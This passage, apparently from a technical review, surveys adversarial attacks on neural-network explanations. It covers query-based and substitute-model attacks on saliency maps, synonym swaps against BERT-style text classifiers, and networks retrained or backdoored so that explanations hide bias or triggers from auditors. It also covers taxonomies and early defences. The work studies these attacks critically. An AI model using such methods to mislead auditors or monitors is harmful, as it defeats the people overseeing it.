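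In the ratio that uses the output, the explanation looks less stable when the output changes less. The max function's output doesn't change at all, so its gradient map would count as extremely unstable. This ratio therefore strengthens the case against the explanation, at least for attacks that hold the output almost constant.

OSR also differs from the attacks because it averages over many similar inputs. Most of them could have maps close to the original while a few have very different ones, and an attacker would search for those few. An average is suitable for choosing an explanation method for everyday use, where nobody is tampering with the pictures, but even then stability shouldn't be the only criterion. Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is how well the scores predict the drop in output from removing the corresponding features. SmoothGrad was the second most robust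 method in their comparison but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients and gradient times input had low robustness and higher fidelity.

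## Do the attacks work without access to the model, and on data other than images?

Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues followed gradients through the network they were attacking, so they needed its weights. Someone attacking a commercial system rarely has them, because the company usually runs the network on its own servers, and users send in pictures and get answers back. An attacker who only wants to change the label can still use the returned scores to track progress. Someone attacking the explanation also has to control the saliency map, which many systems don't show.

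If a system returns both the scores and the map for each input, an attacker can try many small changes and keep those that bring the map closer to the goal. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, assumed access to both and used a long search, while Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, assumed the same access and used a single step. If the system returns only scores, the attacker can check the prediction but has to guess the map. One way is to develop the attack on a substitute network and hope that it also fools the target. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, combined a substitute network with queries for scores.

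| | Tamam and colleagues | Abdukhamidov and colleagues | Pesce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chosen map, same prediction | Wrong label, original map | Different map, same prediction |
| Target returns | Scores and maps | Scores | Scores and maps |
| Queries per picture | 50,000 | About 200 on average | Not reported |
| Networks | VGG16, Inception-v3, MobileNet | ResNet-50, DenseNet-169 | ResNet-18, ViT-B/16 |
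| Explanation methods | Gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP, DeepLIFT | CAM | Gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP |
| Largest change to a pixel value | No limit | 8 steps of 255 | 8 to 38 steps, depending on the setting |

### Estimating the gradient from queries

Tamam and colleagues minimise nearly the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues, with one term for the map and one for the network's output. Because they can't compute the gradient of this loss, they estimate it with an evolution strategy. In each round, the attacker adds random noise to the current picture $\hat{x}$ to make $\lambda$ copies $z_k$, submits them all, calculates the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of each from the returned scores and map, and combines the results:

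$$\nabla_{\hat{x}} J \approx \frac{1}{\lambda \sigma^2} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\,(z_k - \hat{x})$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $J$ is the average loss over all such noisy copies. Suppose a pixel has the value 100. One copy, where the pixel is 101, has a loss of 3, and another, where it is 99, has a loss of 5. The sum is $3 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot (-1) = -2$. The loss seems to fall as the pixel gets brighter, so the attacker brightens it. With thousands of pixels changing at once, each estimate is very noisy, which is why the search takes so many queries.

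This also makes a softplus copy of the network unnecessary, because noisy copies of the input can land on the other side of a crease, where the saliency map is different.

For each combination of network and explanation method, Tamam and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of images from ImageNet or CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They altered one image in each pair so that its map would match the other's. Every altered image kept its label. In many runs the map stopped improving after about 25,000 queries. At one query per second, the full 50,000 queries would take 14 hours, and the system's operator might well notice.

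It is less clear how closely the maps matched their targets. Tamam and colleagues call the two essentially identical in their example pictures. For VGG16 on ImageNet, they report a mean squared error of about $10^{-10}$ for four of the explanation methods and about ten times that for guided backpropagation. If the scores in each map add up to 1, as in the comparisons by Dombrowski and colleagues, the average score in a 224-by-224 map is about 0.00002. The typical error per pixel is then about half that average for the four methods and one and a half times it for guided backpropagation, so the maps could look alike but wouldn't match pixel by pixel. Tamam and colleagues also observe that a smaller distance doesn't always make an attack more convincing.

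The size of the change to the picture is also a problem. Tamam and colleagues want the altered picture to stay close to the original, but their loss has no term for this. On VGG16 with ImageNet, the mean squared change grew from 0.010 after 10,000 queries to 0.033 after 50,000. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value moved by about 46 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which would be easy to see. If they were first standardised, as is usual for these networks, it moved by nearer 10 steps. An attacker could stop early to limit the change, but the map would then match the target less closely.

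They conclude that the gradient is the least robust method and guided backpropagation the most robust. The second claim doesn't hold for Inception-v3, where both methods had the lowest errors, meaning they were the easiest to manipulate. Guided backpropagation's resistance on other networks is also a weak reason to use it, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps barely depend on the network's weights.

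### Guessing the map from a substitute

Abdukhamidov and colleagues worked on a black-box version of the joint attack that Zhang and colleagues had introduced for attackers with full access to the model. They built on AdvEdge, a white-box joint attack that concentrates its changes on edges within the region the saliency map highlights.

The attacker first runs AdvEdge on the substitute to produce pictures that the substitute mislabels while its map stays close to the original. These pictures become the starting population of a genetic algorithm. In each round, the algorithm picks two pictures at random, compares their fitness using the target's scores, mixes parts of the better one with the other, and adds small random changes. It stops when a picture succeeds or after 50,000 queries.

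The team tested 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, that the target had labelled correctly with more than 60% confidence. With ResNet-50 as the substitute and DenseNet-169 as the target, the attack succeeded on 99% of the photographs after an average of 210 queries. With the two models swapped, it succeeded on all of them after an average of 189. These low averages suggest that many of the pictures were already close to fooling the target before the genetic algorithm began.

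The success rate measures the attack on the classifier. For the maps, Abdukhamidov and colleagues show examples and plot how much the highlighted regions overlap before and after the attack, and they describe the maps as hard to tell apart. The test also favoured the attacker. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, and CAM produces coarse maps that probably highlight the same object in both. The attacker also used the target's explanation method on the substitute. A real attacker might guess the wrong method, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

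### Blending in features from another class

Pesce and colleagues replaced the search with a recipe, which they call eXIAA. If the network labels a photograph "dog" and gives its second-highest score to "cat", the attacker finds a photograph that the network very confidently labels "cat". The explanation method then shows which pixel values in the cat photograph contributed most to that label. The attacker blends only those values into the dog photograph:

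$$\hat{x}_i = (1 - \alpha)\, x_i + \alpha\, \bar{x}_i$$

where $x$ is the dog, $\bar{x}$ is the cat and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. The attack can't produce a chosen map, only a different one. It also isn't quite as cheap as "one step" suggests, because the attacker needs the network's scores for a collection of cat photographs, though these can serve for many attacks.

Pesce and colleagues say the human eye can't distinguish the altered photograph from the original. They tested values of $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and describe the strongest changes as "quite visible". The formula changes a pixel value by at most $255\alpha$, so only the weakest setting stays within the limit of 8 steps that Ghorbani and colleagues used. For the other settings, they support the claim of invisibility with plots of the structural similarity index, but did not test it on people.

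They measure success as the total absolute difference between the two maps, as a percentage of the original map's total. They don't first scale the maps to the same total, so doubling every score would count as a 100% change even though the relative importance of the pixels stayed the same.

Pesce and colleagues compare their attack only with random Gaussian noise. They criticise earlier attacks for requiring access to the model or many steps, but they don't run any of them. They leave out the attack by Tamam and colleagues, which, like theirs, needs only scores and maps. The comparison with noise is also uneven, because at the same setting the blend changes both the photograph and the network's confidence more than noise does. The results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference inputs to approximate Shapley values, show how much this difference matters.

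| | ResNet-18: change in map | ResNet-18: change in confidence | ViT-B/16: change in map | ViT-B/16: change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend, $\alpha = 0.03$, top 10% of features | 37.6% | 1.06 points | 71.9% | 1.08 points |
| Noise, same setting | 35.4% | 0.43 points | 31.5% | 0.18 points |
| Noise, stronger setting | 50.4% | 1.04 points | 84.8% | 1.01 points |

Noise changes the map more than the blend does when both disturb the network's confidence about equally. The blend's advantage in the paper's main comparison therefore comes partly from disturbing the network more. This doesn't prove that noise is the better attack, because the stronger noise may be easier to see. With ResNet-18 and only the top 1% of features, noise changed the DeepLIFT SHAP map more than the blend did even at the same setting.

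### Replacing words

A text classifier converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often several hundred long. The saliency map has one score per word. An attacker could calculate a small change to the embeddings that alters the explanation, but the result would almost never match actual words, so it couldn't be entered as text. Attackers therefore replace words with near-synonyms. Instead of using a perturbation bound, they limit the share of words they replace and require each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original.

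Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked integrated gradients and LIME in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. They ranked the words of a text by how much the prediction changed when each was removed. Starting with the most important word, they tried up to 50 replacements for each, discarded those that changed the predicted label, and kept the one that changed the explanation most. Because the search only compares finished explanations, it also works on LIME, unlike Dombrowski and colleagues' gradient-based attack.

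They used film reviews and news items to test three classifiers, including an adversarially trained version of BERT, a language network from 2018. For 500 sentences from film reviews, these were the average rank correlations between the original and altered integrated gradients maps, where "Random" means that they chose among the permitted replacements at random.

| Words replaced | DistilBERT, attack | DistilBERT, random | Adversarially trained BERT, attack | Adversarially trained BERT, random |
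|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Random replacements alone produce more than half of the drop in DistilBERT's first row. The figures for LIME are almost the same as in that row, at 0.64 for the attack and 0.79 for random replacements, though LIME's random sampling may explain part of its drop. The attack had even less effect on which words made up the more important half of the sentence. With up to 10% of words replaced, 77% of the words in that half stayed there, compared with 81% for random replacements.

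Replacing a word can also change a sentence's meaning, in which case the explanation should change too. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". DistilBERT still labels it negative, but its confidence falls from 98% to 57%. The results for RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, are stronger evidence against the explanations, because its maps also changed but its average confidence stayed at 98% after four replacements.

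Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, aimed the search more directly at the explanation. Their attack ranks words by how much masking each one changes the map, then tries 15 synonyms for each. Replacing four words in a 45-word news item takes at least 105 queries (45 to rank the words and 60 to test synonyms), far fewer than the 50,000 for a picture. The researchers attacked gradient maps, integrated gradients and attention weights, which measure how strongly a network draws on each word, in six types of classifier and on five datasets. In every case, the attack lowered the correlation between maps more than random replacements did. The choice of synonym mattered more than the choice of word to replace.

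In one news item about Romania offering the US military an air base, replacing three words reduced the Pearson correlation between the maps to −0.07, while confidence only fell from 99% to 97%. But one replacement changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton". Ivankay and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, but swapping one politician for another changes the meaning of the text. Their automatic measure of similarity in meaning stayed above 0.7 in most cases, which evidently allows such errors. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) addresses this weakness by using language models to suggest replacements that fit the context, and reports larger changes in the explanations with more fluent text.

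Ivankay and colleagues also tested attacks that don't require seeing the target's explanations. Texts altered for one classifier or explanation method disrupted the explanations of others more than random replacements did, though much less than a direct attack. They then compiled lists of the most common replacements, which an attacker can apply without any queries. These lists also lowered the correlations, but they made the texts harder to read. For example, the list for film reviews replaces "movie" with "cinematographic".

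### Security software

In computer security, the person who supplies the input often has a reason to deceive. A malware writer controls the detector's input, and an analyst may use the explanation to decide which alerts to investigate. The inputs are often tables of measurements, so an attacker has to keep the values plausible and the program working, rather than make the change invisible.

Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020), in *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, attacked gradient-based explanations of such tables two years before Tamam and colleagues attacked explanations of images. Tamam and colleagues therefore claim to be first only for image classification. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, extended this work to six attack procedures against SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, in systems that detect phishing, malware,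 network intrusions and fraudulent websites.

### Results for transformers

Pesce and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them through attention. They conclude that it is more vulnerable to their attack than ResNet-18, although its predictions are more stable. At the weakest setting, with the top 10% of features, the transformer was clearly more vulnerable only for DeepLIFT SHAP. The gradient map changed by about 50% in both networks, and the integrated gradients map changed slightly less in the transformer (38%) than in ResNet-18 (41%). At the strongest setting, all three maps changed more in the transformer.

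For text, Ivankay and colleagues found that no type of classifier had significantly more robust gradient maps or integrated gradients than the others. Attention weights in transformers seemed more robust. The researchers also attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately and found that heads in later layers were generally easier to disrupt.

These text experiments cover classifiers that choose among two to five labels. A large language model produces a long answer one piece at a time, and each piece can have its own saliency map, so an attacker would have to control many maps while keeping the answer the same. Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Ivankay and colleagues tested this. They used GPT-2, an early text-generating model, only to judge how natural the altered sentences were.

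## How has the literature classified attacks on explanations?

Most of the attacks described so far change an input but not the network. A company that sells a network can also change the weights, the training data and the software that produces the explanation. If its lending network relies on applicants' race, the company could alter any of these so that an auditor sees a harmless explanation.

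Three surveys cover this wider range. Baniecki and Biecek sort attacks by what the attacker changes. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, also consider the attacker's goal. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, start from what a person who sees the label and the explanation would notice.

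### Sorting by what the attacker changes

Baniecki and Biecek write $f$ for the model and $g(f, x)$ for the explanation of its prediction for the input $x$. A single arrow marks something that the attacker changes, and a long double arrow leads to the result. They describe an attack on the explanation, which they file under "adversarial example", as

$$x \to x' \;\Longrightarrow\; \begin{cases} g(f, x) \neq g(f, x') \\ f(x) \approx f(x') \end{cases}$$

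The attacker replaces the photograph $x$ with $x'$. No arrow follows $f$, so the model is unchanged. The explanation changes, but the prediction stays about the same.

The notation can also describe a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a network and later triggers with a pattern in the input, such as a sticker. In the version called full disguise, the attacker changes the training data $X$, which produces a different model $f'$, and then adds the trigger to an input:

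$$\left.\begin{aligned} X \to X' &\Rightarrow f \to f' \\ x &\to x' \end{aligned}\right\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \begin{cases} g(f, x) \approx g(f', x') \\ f'(x) \neq f'(x') \end{cases}$$

The trigger changes the new model's prediction, but the explanation still looks like the one the original model gave for the clean input.

Baniecki and Biecek list ten types of attack. In this table, "same" means approximately the same.

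| Attack type | What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | One input | New explanation, same prediction |
| Data poisoning (biased sampling) | The dataset that the explanation method uses | New explanation |
| Data poisoning (in training) | The training data, and through it the weights | New explanation |
| Backdoor (fooling) | Training data, model and input | New explanation, same prediction |
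| Backdoor (red herring) | Training data, model and input | New explanation, new prediction |
| Backdoor (full disguise) | Training data, model and input | Same explanation, new prediction |
| Model manipulation | The weights | New explanation for every input, same predictions |
| Adversarial model (against a local explanation) | The whole model | New explanation for at least one input, same predictions |
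| Adversarial model (against a fairness metric) | The whole model | New value of the metric, same predictions |
| Trust manipulation | The explanation | New explanation that still imitates the model closely |

Biased sampling works because some explanation methods describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, so their results depend on the data as well as the model. Baniecki and Biecek give the example of a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. An attacker could make a patient's sex appear important or unimportant by altering three other features in the data, without changing the sex column or the model.

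To study trust manipulation, Lakkaraju and Bastani wrote sets of simple rules that closely imitated a model for bail decisions. Several different sets can do this because correlated features in such data can often stand in for one another. In their user study, people trusted the model less when the rules mentioned race or gender, and more when the rules mentioned features that experts would consider relevant. Someone could therefore win people's trust by choosing which of these rule sets to show them.

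### Retraining the network to mislead

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a lazy developer whose network relies on race and sex to predict people's income. The developer hides this instead of fixing it, by retraining the network so that its saliency map gives the two features no importance, and then submits it to a regulator who has never seen the original. Heo and colleagues retrained a network with eight convolutional layers in the same way, and its accuracy stayed essentially the same.

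The main experiments used three networks already trained on ImageNet (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) and trained them further to produce correct labels but misleading saliency maps. One version made the map highlight the border of the image, regardless of its content. Others lowered the scores of the pixels that had mattered most, or moved the map's centre of mass, an objective taken from Ghorbani and colleagues. Accuracy fell by about 2% when the networks had one guess per image and about 1% when they had five.

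An attacker who alters inputs has to repeat the work for every photograph, whereas one who retrains the network alters its weights once, and the maps then mislead even for photographs the attacker has never seen. Heo and colleagues checked this on 10,000 validation photographs. The table shows the frame version's success rate for each explanation method they trained the network to mislead.

| Network | Trained to mislead | Grad-CAM misled | LRP misled | Gradient misled |
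|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |

They computed all these maps at a late layer, so the maps show regions rather than pixels. They chose the success threshold empirically.

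Heo and colleagues say that the attack transfers, meaning that a network trained to mislead one explanation method also misleads others. The table supports this only in part. Networks trained against LRP usually misled the gradient too, but networks trained against Grad-CAM almost never misled LRP. A regulator who compared Grad-CAM and LRP maps would often have seen them disagree.

They also tried to swap the explanations of two classes, using images they assembled from photographs of African elephants and fire engines. After retraining, the map for "elephant" was supposed to highlight the fire engines, and the map for "fire engine" the elephants. The swap worked clearly on VGG19 and almost as well on ResNet50, but failed on DenseNet121.

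Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish a manipulated model that is about as accurate as the original from one that agrees with it on almost every input. Similar accuracy is the weaker condition. Suppose the original network labels 75 of 100 photographs correctly and the retrained one labels 73. They might disagree on only two photographs, or on as many as 52 if each is right wherever the other is wrong. The distinction matters because a different saliency map may well be appropriate when the prediction has changed.

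In the income example, even complete agreement would leave open the possibility that the retrained network had really stopped using race, in which case its new map would be accurate. Predictive accuracy can't settle this, because other features can stand in for race. A better check would be to change the race in a person's record and see whether the prediction changes. The doubt is much smaller for the ImageNet networks, since a network could hardly tell a streetcar from an elephant from the picture's frame.

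### Using behaviour where there is no data

Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Real photographs occupy a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. A network's behaviour away from this surface has no effect on its test results but can affect its explanations.

Suppose a network has two inputs, and the second is a corner pixel that is black (value 0) in every real picture.

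| | Original | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Network | $f(x) = x_1$ | $f'(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$ |
| Output for the real picture (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |

The two networks give the same output for every real picture, but the manipulated network's gradient map marks the corner pixel as the most important.

In 2020, Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this for gradient-based explanations. Given a network, there is another with the same outputs on the data manifold whose maps come close to ones the attacker has chosen. The attacker can't choose the maps completely, because the outputs on the manifold fix the gradient in the directions along it. In the example, the first feature's score has to remain 1. But a picture has far more pixels than the manifold has dimensions. If pictures of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, lay on a surface with 20 dimensions,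 the attacker could set the gradient freely in the other 764 directions.

The proof is stronger than the experiments by Heo and colleagues in one way, because the predictions on real data needn't change at all. It shows that such a network exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so Anders and colleagues also ran experiments. Baniecki and Biecek record tests on credit data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with attacks on the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP.

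LIME and SHAP don't need the gradient, but they have a similar weakness. Both feed the model altered copies of an input, and many of these copies resemble no real case. A copy of a loan application might combine an age of 19 with 30 years of employment. Slack and colleagues (2020) trained a detector to tell such copies from real cases. Their model used the detector to apply a biased rule to real cases and a harmless rule to the copies, so LIME and SHAP described the harmless rule.

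One of their example models predicts the rate of violent crime in American communities and relies on the share of white residents. After the attack, the explanation could rank one or two irrelevant features above race, while the predictions for real communities stayed as biased as before. The method works with any predictive model, not only neural networks. It depends on the detector, because a copy that the detector mistakes for a real case gets the biased answer and reveals the bias.

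An outside auditor may find such deception hard to detect. Merrer and Trédan considered a company that answers queries over the internet and returns explanations from a substitute model that looks fair. Baniecki and Biecek report that users would need an impractically large number of queries to detect the substitution.

### Hiding the attack behind a trigger

A network whose maps always highlight the picture frame would soon look suspicious. A backdoor avoids this by keeping the maps normal unless the input contains the trigger.

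Viering and colleagues showed this for Grad-CAM in 2019, with a VGG network trained on ImageNet. They altered the network so that it labeled a photograph of an otter "otter" with or without a sticker. The map looked normal without the sticker, but adding it made the network produce the attacker's map. (Baniecki and Biecek's text describes the sticker as a way to restore the original explanation, but their illustration shows the opposite.) Fang and Choromanska later built a backdoor with a trigger that people can't see, also meant to change the map but keep the label.

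Some attacks change the saliency map but leave the predicted label correct. Noppel and colleagues (2023) added backdoors that also change the label. In a red-herring attack, the trigger changes the label and produces a map that draws attention away from the trigger. In a full disguise, the trigger changes the label but leaves the map unchanged.

Researchers have proposed using saliency maps to find ordinary backdoors. If a sticker causes the wrong label, an accurate map should highlight the sticker. The Februus defence uses Grad-CAM to locate triggers this way, but Noppel and Wressnegger report that an attacker can bypass it by also controlling the explanation. Noppel's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, describes a similar attack on Drebin, an Android malware detector.

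The notation of Baniecki and Biecek suggests that attackers plant these backdoors by poisoning the training data. Poisoning is a common way to plant backdoors that change labels, but it seems to be much harder to use for backdoors that change explanations. In a student project that Noppel describes, the attacker had to alter every batch of training data, with about 100 rounds of optimisation for each. The attack worked in some settings, but a different graphics card or order of batches was enough to make it fail. For now, the main risk comes from suppliers who train the network themselves. An attacker who can also alter each input when the network is in use has an easier task, because the poisoned data can change the label while a separate change to the input controls the map.

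### Sorting by the attacker's means and goal

Noppel and Wressnegger classify each attack in three ways. The first is by what the attacker can alter: the input, the model, or the whole system, which includes the code that computes and displays the explanation. Noppel's thesis adds the training dataset as a separate category.

The literature also classifies attacks by whether they change the predicted label, the saliency map, or both. A prediction-preserving attack changes the map but keeps the label, an explanation-preserving attack changes the label but keeps the map, and a dual attack changes both. The term "joint attack", as used here, covers both explanation-preserving and dual attacks.

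The thesis also introduces explanation-only attacks, in which the attacker alters the map regardless of the label. The printed formula for these attacks minimises the difference between the original and manipulated maps, which would leave the map unchanged, so it presumably has the wrong sign.

Finally, Noppel and Wressnegger consider how precisely the attacker chooses the new map. They add semi-targeted attacks to the targeted and untargeted ones already described. In a semi-targeted attack, a rule produces a separate target from each original map. For example, the attacker might invert every map, so that bright regions become dark and dark regions become bright. For a single photograph this is the same as a targeted attack, but over many photographs the network has to follow the rule rather than reproduce one picture.

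One study can fall into several of these groups. Heo and colleagues' attack on the most important pixels is untargeted, because the importance can move anywhere, while their swap of the explanations for elephants and fire engines is semi-targeted.

### Sorting by what a person would notice

Vadillo and colleagues object that work on attacks often ignores who reads the explanation and why. With an ordinary adversarial example, a person sees only the input. With an explainable system, the person also sees the label and the reasons for it, and can compare them with their own judgement. This gives the following cases, numbered as in the original.

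| Case | Label | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 | Correct | Differs from the one a person would give |
| A.2.1 | Wrong | Supports the wrong label |
| A.2.2 | Wrong | Fits neither the wrong label nor the correct one |
| A.3 | Wrong | Makes sense to a person as a reason for the correct label |

Case A.1 can do harm even though the label is right. Suppose a bank's model correctly rejects a loan application, but an attack makes the explanation show the wrong reason. The applicant then works on the wrong problem and gets rejected again.

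A.3 seems self-defeating because the explanation contradicts the label, so Vadillo and colleagues suggest that an attacker look for an ambiguous explanation that fits both. If a photograph shows a large dog and a small cat, a map that highlights the cat makes the label "cat" seem reasonable, and the viewer may not object that the dog is the main subject. A.2.2 is the hardest to use unnoticed because nothing matches.

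They then describe eight situations that differ in the user's expertise and the purpose of the explanation. In a self-driving car, nobody has time to read an explanation, so the attacker needs to change only the label. A user with no expertise will accept almost anything. A user with high expertise will notice a wrong label or explanation, so the attacker can exploit only ambiguity. In predictive maintenance, the explanation can matter more than the prediction, because an engineer wants to know why a machine will fail.

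Vadillo and colleagues also describe human error confirmation, an attack that does not require a wrong explanation. When a doctor has made a wrong diagnosis that the model would have corrected, the attacker makes the model agree with the doctor.

This framework is based on argument rather than experiments. It assumes that an expert recognises a wrong output "by definition", and Vadillo and colleagues acknowledge that expertise is hard to measure. Baniecki and Biecek cite one relevant test, by Schneider and colleagues, in which 140 people recruited online saw artificially manipulated explanations and judged whether a model had correctly classified the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers concluded from 3,500 answers that such explanations can deceive many people. The result fits the prediction for users without expertise, but it is weak evidence about doctors or engineers.

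### Studies that fit badly

Baniecki and Biecek classify the study by Kindermans and colleagues under adversarial examples, but their definition of that category requires a single model that gives about the same prediction for the original and altered inputs. Kindermans and colleagues shifted the input and also adjusted the network's bias to offset the shift, so they compared two models.

| | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, 4) |
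|---|---|---|
| Original network, bias 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Corrected network, bias 3 | 4 | 1 |

The original network gives different outputs for the two inputs, so the example doesn't meet the definition. The corrected network also gives different outputs for them, so the study doesn't fit the definition of a fooling backdoor either, although that type allows changes to both the model and the input. The outputs match only when the original network receives the original input and the corrected network receives the shifted one, and none of the ten definitions includes that comparison.

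Noppel and Wressnegger don't list this study among the attacks, but it fits their scheme. If the system includes the step that encodes the picture, the study's attack is a prediction-preserving manipulation of the system, because it changes only the explanation and leaves the prediction for every picture the same.

Joint attacks fit Baniecki and Biecek's list less well. Baniecki and Biecek classify the attack by Zhang and colleagues as an adversarial example, although it changed the label and kept the map close to the original, which is the reverse of the definition of that type. They also put the attack by Subramanya and colleagues there, which changed the label with a visible patch and kept the patch from standing out in the Grad-CAM map. The list has a full-disguise type for backdoors but no such type for attacks that change only the input. Noppel and Wressnegger avoid this gap by recording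 the attacker's means and goal separately. In the scheme of Vadillo and colleagues, the attack by Zhang and colleagues belongs under A.3 if the original map made sense to a person.

The classification of the attack by Slack and colleagues depends on what one counts as part of the model. Baniecki and Biecek treat the biased rule, the detector and the harmless rule as one adversarial model. Noppel and Wressnegger cite the study as an example of manipulating the system. Both descriptions are accurate, but an auditor might prefer the second because it is a reminder to inspect the surrounding software as well as the weights.

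Attacks that hide a bias do not fit easily into the classification by Vadillo and colleagues. Suppose a network recognises dogs by the grass around them, and an attack moves its saliency map from the grass to the dog's head. The label is correct and the explanation is the one a person would give, so this isn't A.1 or any other case in the table. Without the attack, the map of the grass would count as A.1, because A.1 compares the explanation with a person's reasons, not the network's. Vadillo and colleagues do mention hidden biases under A.1, but their cases start from an input whose original explanation was already correct.

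Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme also has a case that it doesn't cover well. They define a targeted attack as one with a single best outcome, the target map, and an untargeted attack as one that tries to get as far as possible from the original map. When Ghorbani and colleagues moved the focus from a truck to a cloud, they rewarded any map with high scores inside the cloud, so many different maps would have been equally good. This attack fits neither definition. "Targeted" is still the natural word for it, but the definition would have to be looser.

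Some attacks use explanations without changing them. These attacks work best when the explanation is accurate, so they are a different problem from attacks that change explanations. Shokri and colleagues, for example, used feature scores to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Baniecki and Biecek include this work in their list of studies but leave blank the entry for what the attacker changes. Pachl, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, separate attacks on explanations from attacks that use them. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) surveys attacks that use explanations to breach privacy.

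### The founding studies compared

In the table below, years before 2019 refer to the first preprint, and later years refer to publication. The "Builds on" column lists the closest earlier attack or method, though most studies drew on several.

| Study | Year | What is changed | What is kept | Explanation methods attacked | Access needed | Builds on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | 2017 | Input | Label | Gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Weights | Step-by-step attacks on labels |
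| Kindermans and colleagues | 2017 | Input encoding and bias | Output for every picture | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Deep Taylor decomposition | Data preparation and first layer | Invariance requirement of Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2018 | Input | Map (the label changes) | Gradient, CAM, mask-based methods | Weights | Projected gradient descent |
| Subramanya and colleagues | 2019 | A patch of the input | Map outside the patch (the label changes) | Grad-CAM | Weights | Adversarial patches |
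| Dombrowski and colleagues | 2019 | Input | Scores of all classes, nearly | Six methods, including the gradient and LRP | Weights | Attack by Ghorbani and colleagues |
| Heo and colleagues | 2019 | Weights | Accuracy, nearly | LRP, Grad-CAM | Control of training | Centre-of-mass objective of Ghorbani and colleagues |
| Viering and colleagues | 2019 | Network, plus a trigger in the input | Label | Grad-CAM | Control of the network and the input | Backdoors that change labels |
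| Slack and colleagues | 2020 | Whole model | Predictions on real data | LIME, SHAP | Control of the deployed model | Sampling in LIME and SHAP |
| Anders and colleagues | 2020 | Weights | Outputs on the data manifold | Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP | Control of the network | Geometric analysis by Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Tamam and colleagues | 2023 | Input | Label | Five methods, including the gradient and DeepLIFT | Returned scores and maps | Loss of Dombrowski and colleagues |
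| Noppel and colleagues | 2023 | Weights, plus a trigger in the input | Label, map or neither, depending on the version | Gradient and Relevance-CAM, among others | Control of training and the input | Retraining by Heo and colleagues, backdoor by Viering and colleagues |

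## How well can explanations be protected?

Most proposed defences assume an attacker who alters the input. They change how the map is computed, train the network so that its maps are harder to change, or prove a limit on how much a map can change. They offer little protection against a dishonest supplier of the network, who could leave the defence out.

The hardest test of a defence is an attacker who knows about it and optimises against it. Zhang and colleagues note that such attackers have often beaten defences meant to protect the predicted label.

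### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues change only how the explanation is computed. The network still makes its prediction with ReLUs, but to compute the saliency map, the user replaces each ReLU with softplus at a low sharpness $\beta$. They call this $\beta$-smoothing and find that a value around 1 works well. The method follows from their curvature bound, which shrinks as $\beta$ does.

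When it is not scaled to length 1, the gradient of the smoothed max function is $(s, 1-s)$, where $s = 1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$.

| $\beta$ | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) |
| 10 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) |
| 1,000 | (1.000, 0.000) | (0.000, 1.000) |

At $\beta = 1$ the two features get nearly equal credit at both inputs, much as they do with Shapley values. To produce the map (0.9, 0.1), an attacker would have to make $x_1$ exceed $x_2$ by 2.2, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

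SmoothGrad has a similar effect, and for a network with a single ReLU, $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove an exact link:

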